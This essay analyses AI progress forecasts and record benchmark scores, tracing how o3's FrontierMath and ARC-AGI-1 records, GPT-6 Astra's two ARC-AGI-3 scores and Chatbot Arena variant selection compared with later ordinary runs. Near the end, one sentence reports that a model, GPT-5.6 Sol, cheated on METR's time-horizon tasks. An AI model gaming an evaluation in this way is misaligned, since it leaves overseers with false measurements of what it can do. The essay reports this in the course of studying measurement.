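Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, as the slower trend lines did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The forecasters also underestimated how fast record scores would rise on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks widely used at the time.

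A first gold medal is a best result. But the panel's error doesn't show that its members should have used a different statistic, because people who forecast by judgement rarely state which results they started from.

Recent forecasts based on explicit data have also been too cautious. The Think Fast study used results from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran Astra on the same tasks and estimated that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but the paper also gives a wider range, and its lower end of 8 minutes is still above the value predicted for 2028.

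The two forecasts that most clearly proved too high were the 87% for SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI's 70% for FrontierMath. Both benchmarks contained faulty tasks.

### The same trends on real work

All of these trends come from tasks that a program can mark, or nearly so. A forecaster who wants to know how much work AI will take over also has to ask whether the same rates apply to ordinary jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks:

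| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If typical tasks in the two groups take 3 and 6 hours, the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. The horizon on OpenAI's real work was much shorter, but it doubled in about five months, which is not much slower than the benchmark trends.

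The comparison looks worse at 80% reliability, where the same curves put the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October. These values are only weak evidence, because both are far below the lengths of the tasks OpenAI lists. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied, and that the gap between forecasts and real work was widening.

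The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the company gave its agents more monitoring tasks, the average would rise even if the agents didn't improve.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. On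 a task like that, forecasters have no trend to extend from either the average result or the best one.

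## Record results tested again under ordinary conditions

Several of the forecasts above tried to predict a record score, and some used one as their starting point. How good a starting point a record is depends on whether other testers can reproduce it and how soon an ordinary run can match it. An ordinary run here means one run of a released model at settings any customer can choose. Even a sound record may take months to match this way. Three OpenAI records, two from December 2024 and one from September 2026, are documented well enough to trace what happened to them afterwards.

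### o3 and the 25% on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that o3 had scored over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every other model solved less than 2%. Those settings let o3 do a great deal of work on each problem. OpenAI had run the test itself, and a month later Fortune (2025) reported that the company had also funded the benchmark.

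OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it within days. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports scores of about 10% for o3 and between 15% and 19% for o4-mini, a smaller model released at the same time. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure for o3 that matched Epoch AI's, but people remembered the 25%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. The choice of problems can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 29 problems that o3 solved in Epoch AI's test (10% of 290) came from the older set of 180, it would have solved only 16% of that set. The released model also differed from the December version. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said every released version of o3 used less computing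 power. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed.

The version of o3 that customers could use therefore didn't match the record. Nobody outside OpenAI retested the system that set the record, so the 25% score remains unconfirmed.

OpenAI's o3-mini had a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, discussed both models in the comments on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025. He wrote that the higher scores might come from extreme computing budgets, tools, a better harness or a majority vote over many answers, and that the public couldn't get such performance from o3-mini. A forecaster who used the 25% or the 32% didn't know what OpenAI had averaged or maximised.

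GPT-5 was the first model known to have reached 25% in an ordinary run. Using its usual harness, Epoch AI measured 25% at medium reasoning effort and 27% at high effort. Epoch AI doesn't date those runs, but its *GPT-5* gives the model's release date as 7 August 2025, and AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) described the model's lead on Epoch AI's benchmarks two days later. The ordinary result therefore came about seven and a half months after the record. ChatGPT Agent also scored 27% in a single run, but OpenAI conducted that test and Epoch AI only graded the answers.

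### Why 25% did not mean a gold medal

The record also led to a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a conversation with Glazer the day after the announcement. He was shocked, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" with an easy gold medal. The inference seemed natural because some FrontierMath problems are hard even for professional mathematicians, and the Olympiad is for school pupils.

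The essay argues that both of them had changed their minds by more than the evidence justified. Its author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, tried o3-mini at high effort on Hungarian school competitions and judged it somewhat worse than he had been in ninth grade. To his knowledge, it couldn't solve any recent Olympiad problem. In one school problem, pupils had to determine whether a grasshopper can land on every positive integer exactly once while its jump lengths also include every positive integer exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in eighth and ninth grade had solved it, but the model got even the final answer wrong every time he tried.

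He considered that OpenAI might have got more out of the model than he could in an ordinary chat window, but he put more weight on a second explanation, the format of the problems. In his experience, it is surprisingly hard to write creative problems with the short, checkable answers that FrontierMath requires. Many problems with such answers can be solved with a familiar idea and a long calculation. Olympiad problems require proofs, which usually depend on a less obvious idea.

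Glazer's reply partly weakened the essay's case. He had read o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run and found that the model used its extra time well, often catching its own mistakes and starting again. The author accepted this as new information, but still didn't know what a 32% score implied about proofs.

Later evidence supports him on that point. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study Google commissioned, reports that Deep Think scored 29% on FrontierMath, a record at the time, but reached only bronze-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. A FrontierMath score above 25% was therefore not enough for gold. Deep Think didn't solve the Olympiad problems that called for more creativity or more intricate proofs.

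Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores with other models in July 2025, seven months after the o3 announcement. Anyone who took the record as a sign that an AI would soon win gold was right, although the reasoning from one test to the other was weak. Someone who tried o3-mini might have wrongly concluded that gold was years away. The essay didn't draw that conclusion, and described progress as very fast.

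### o3-preview and the price of 87.5%

ARC-AGI-1 is an older ARC Prize benchmark of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of the December version of o3, which ARC Prize later called o3-preview. On 100 tasks that ARC Prize keeps private, the system scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system used the samples to reach an answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had scored 5%.

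ARC Prize checked these scores itself, so they are better evidence than the FrontierMath claim, but they still came from unusual conditions. OpenAI had trained the system on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The larger run cost about $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 for a person.

According to a second BusinessGhana report, ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the record at about $3,000 per task and later at possibly $30,000. It based these estimates on other models' prices because OpenAI had not yet set one for o3. The $4,560 figure is a revision from December 2025, based on the price of o3-pro.

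In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model returned no answer on 7 of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Seven more correct answers would have raised the score only to 60%, so missing answers can't explain all of the drop from the preview version's 75.7%.

At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. Its accuracy on those was 82%, close to the December record. ARC Prize found that o3 was more likely to be right on the tasks it returned first, and it kept the result off its leaderboard. The 82% is therefore an average over an easier set of tasks. Counted over all 100 tasks, o3's roughly 30 correct answers would be a score of about 30%.

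Released models then caught up in stages:

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | not given |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66% | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44, estimated |
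| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |

The two Gemini results come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Deep Think equalled the record after 11 months, but it was also a preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced the GPT-5.2 Pro score on 11 December 2025, nine days less than a year after the record. On 100 tasks, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points, so GPT-5.2 Pro clearly matched o3-preview but may not have beaten it.

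Cost fell much more than the score rose. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, quotes ARC Prize's estimate that the same level of performance had become about 390 times cheaper in a year. That factor depends on the price assumed for o3-preview. With the earlier estimates of $3,000 and $30,000, it would be about 260 or 2,600. In December 2024, ARC Prize had predicted that costs would fall dramatically over the following months and years, and any of these factors would confirm that.

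### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from a change of harness. ARC Prize tested the same model on the same private games both times. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, while the other harness adds OpenAI's own memory features.

ARC Prize sees different uses for the two results. The 62.7% can be used to compare companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also measures whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. The 99.9% shows what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's tools. With those tools and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

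Neither score supports a claim about general ability. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

Comparisons with earlier models went wrong when people mixed the harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Sol's score came from the standard harness. The proper pairs are these:

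| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| With OpenAI's memory features | 38.3% | 99.9% |

The rise is 55 points with the standard harness and about 62 with OpenAI's features, rather than the 92 in the mixed comparison. The lower row is less exact because OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself on the public games, where Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness.

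OpenAI had an interest in arguing that the standard harness made its model look weak, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed that the harness greatly affected scores. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's features, 34 points more than its best result without them.

With the same features, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower. Fortune (2026) reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement listed 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the published version listed 99.99%. The change would be consistent with OpenAI switching from the highest setting to the best-scoring one. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal, and noted that ARC Prize's independent test had also found 99.9%. On one evaluation in the same announcement, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable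 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Forecasters who copy a record score on launch day should check it again a week later.

The lag for Astra's 99.9% can't be measured until a model reaches that level on the standard harness. ARC Prize has promised to report results on both harnesses in future. A comparison over a shorter period is already possible for Sol, whose best-elicitation result in late July was 38.3%. Astra scored well above that on the standard harness in early September. A forecaster who knew only Sol's 7.8% would have had much less reason to expect this.

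### Choosing the best variant before publication

All these records came with some account of how the testers got them, but selection is harder to correct when it happens before anyone outside the company sees a score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by users' votes. They found that a few companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

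In the study's simulation, picking the best of ten variants raised the expected score by about 100 points on the site's rating scale. Part of such a gain is real, because variants differ in quality and the company may release the best one. The rest is luck, the winner's curse described earlier. To gauge the luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, and their ratings ended up 17 points apart.

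One pair is weak evidence, but if identical models typically differ by 17 points, the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The highest rating among ten identical copies would then be about 23 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 about 30 points too high. By this rough estimate, most of the simulated 100 points would have to come from real differences between variants.

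LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the analysis. It said that it had described its pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, that all companies were welcome to submit more models, and that those submitting fewer weren't being treated unfairly. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models that people can't use.

The reply reasonably answers the charge of favouritism, but readers still can't correct a score for selection without knowing how many variants the company tried. The site could remove the part of the selection effect that is due to luck by calculating the rating only from votes cast after the selection.

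New votes don't help if the company releases a different version of the model from the one people voted on, because even an accurate score then describes the wrong version. The BusinessGhana report on o3 also mentions that Meta admitted in April 2025 to advertising scores from a version of a model that differed from the one it gave to developers.

Selection also distorts a trend line if companies start testing more variants than before, and outsiders can't see when that happens.

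### What the o3 records showed early

The case for paying attention to records is stronger than the retests of o3 suggest. Suppose a forecaster wanted to predict the best released model's score in December 2025 and simply assumed that it would equal some earlier result. The record from a year before would have been a better choice than the best score by a released model in April 2025:

| Basis | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI-1 |
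|---|---|---|
| Record of December 2024 | 25% | 87.5% |
| Best released model, April 2025 | 19% | 53% |
| Best released model, December 2025 | 40% | 90.5% |

The December 2025 figure for FrontierMath is OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.2, obtained with a programming tool and maximum effort, so it may be a little high. The average and the record were both too low on both benchmarks, but the record was closer each time and was available four months earlier.

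A forecast of no change is easy to beat, and a trend line does better. On ARC-AGI-1, a straight line through the released o3's 53% and GPT-5's 66% reaches about 80% by the date of GPT-5.2. That is a fair forecast of the actual 90.5%, but nobody could have drawn the line before August 2025. In December 2024, the record was the only public evidence that such scores were possible.

OpenAI had reached 87.5% partly by taking 1,024 samples per task, which used 172 times as much computing as the smaller run and raised the score by 12 points. Ordinary models plausibly also caught up because they became cheaper and better at using a single attempt, so customers no longer needed to buy so many samples. When a record depends mainly on a large budget, later models tend to match it on a small one, but this doesn't hold for records that depend on leaked questions or a faulty grader. Forecasters therefore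 need to know how a system got its score as well as whether the number is right. METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how far a result can move when the model has cheated.

Average results can also mislead forecasters, by setting the starting point too low. The released o3's score of 10% on FrontierMath was a sound measurement of what customers could get, but OpenAI had made that model cheaper and faster. A forecaster who took the score as the state of the technology in April 2025 would have started from less than half of what OpenAI said it had achieved four months earlier. Starting too low is a more serious error than starting too high in forecasts of when a well-funded developer or attacker can first do something dangerous.

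But a record doesn't show when ordinary runs will reach the same score. In December 2024, no one could tell from the records of 25% and 87.5% whether ordinary runs would take seven months, a year or five years to catch up. The lags turned out to be seven and a half and twelve months, but applying them to the next record assumes that progress continues at the speed of 2025.

Famous records are also not a random sample. People still discuss o3's records because they were surprising and later models matched them. A record that came from a contaminated test, or that no later model approached, is more likely to be forgotten. The cases here also all come from one company and involve puzzles and mathematics problems that a program can mark. Only the two from December 2024 can be fully judged so far. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of two would be compatible with as few as 22%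 of records being matched within a year. A better estimate would require listing every record on a fixed set of benchmarks as developers announce them, then checking each one a year later.
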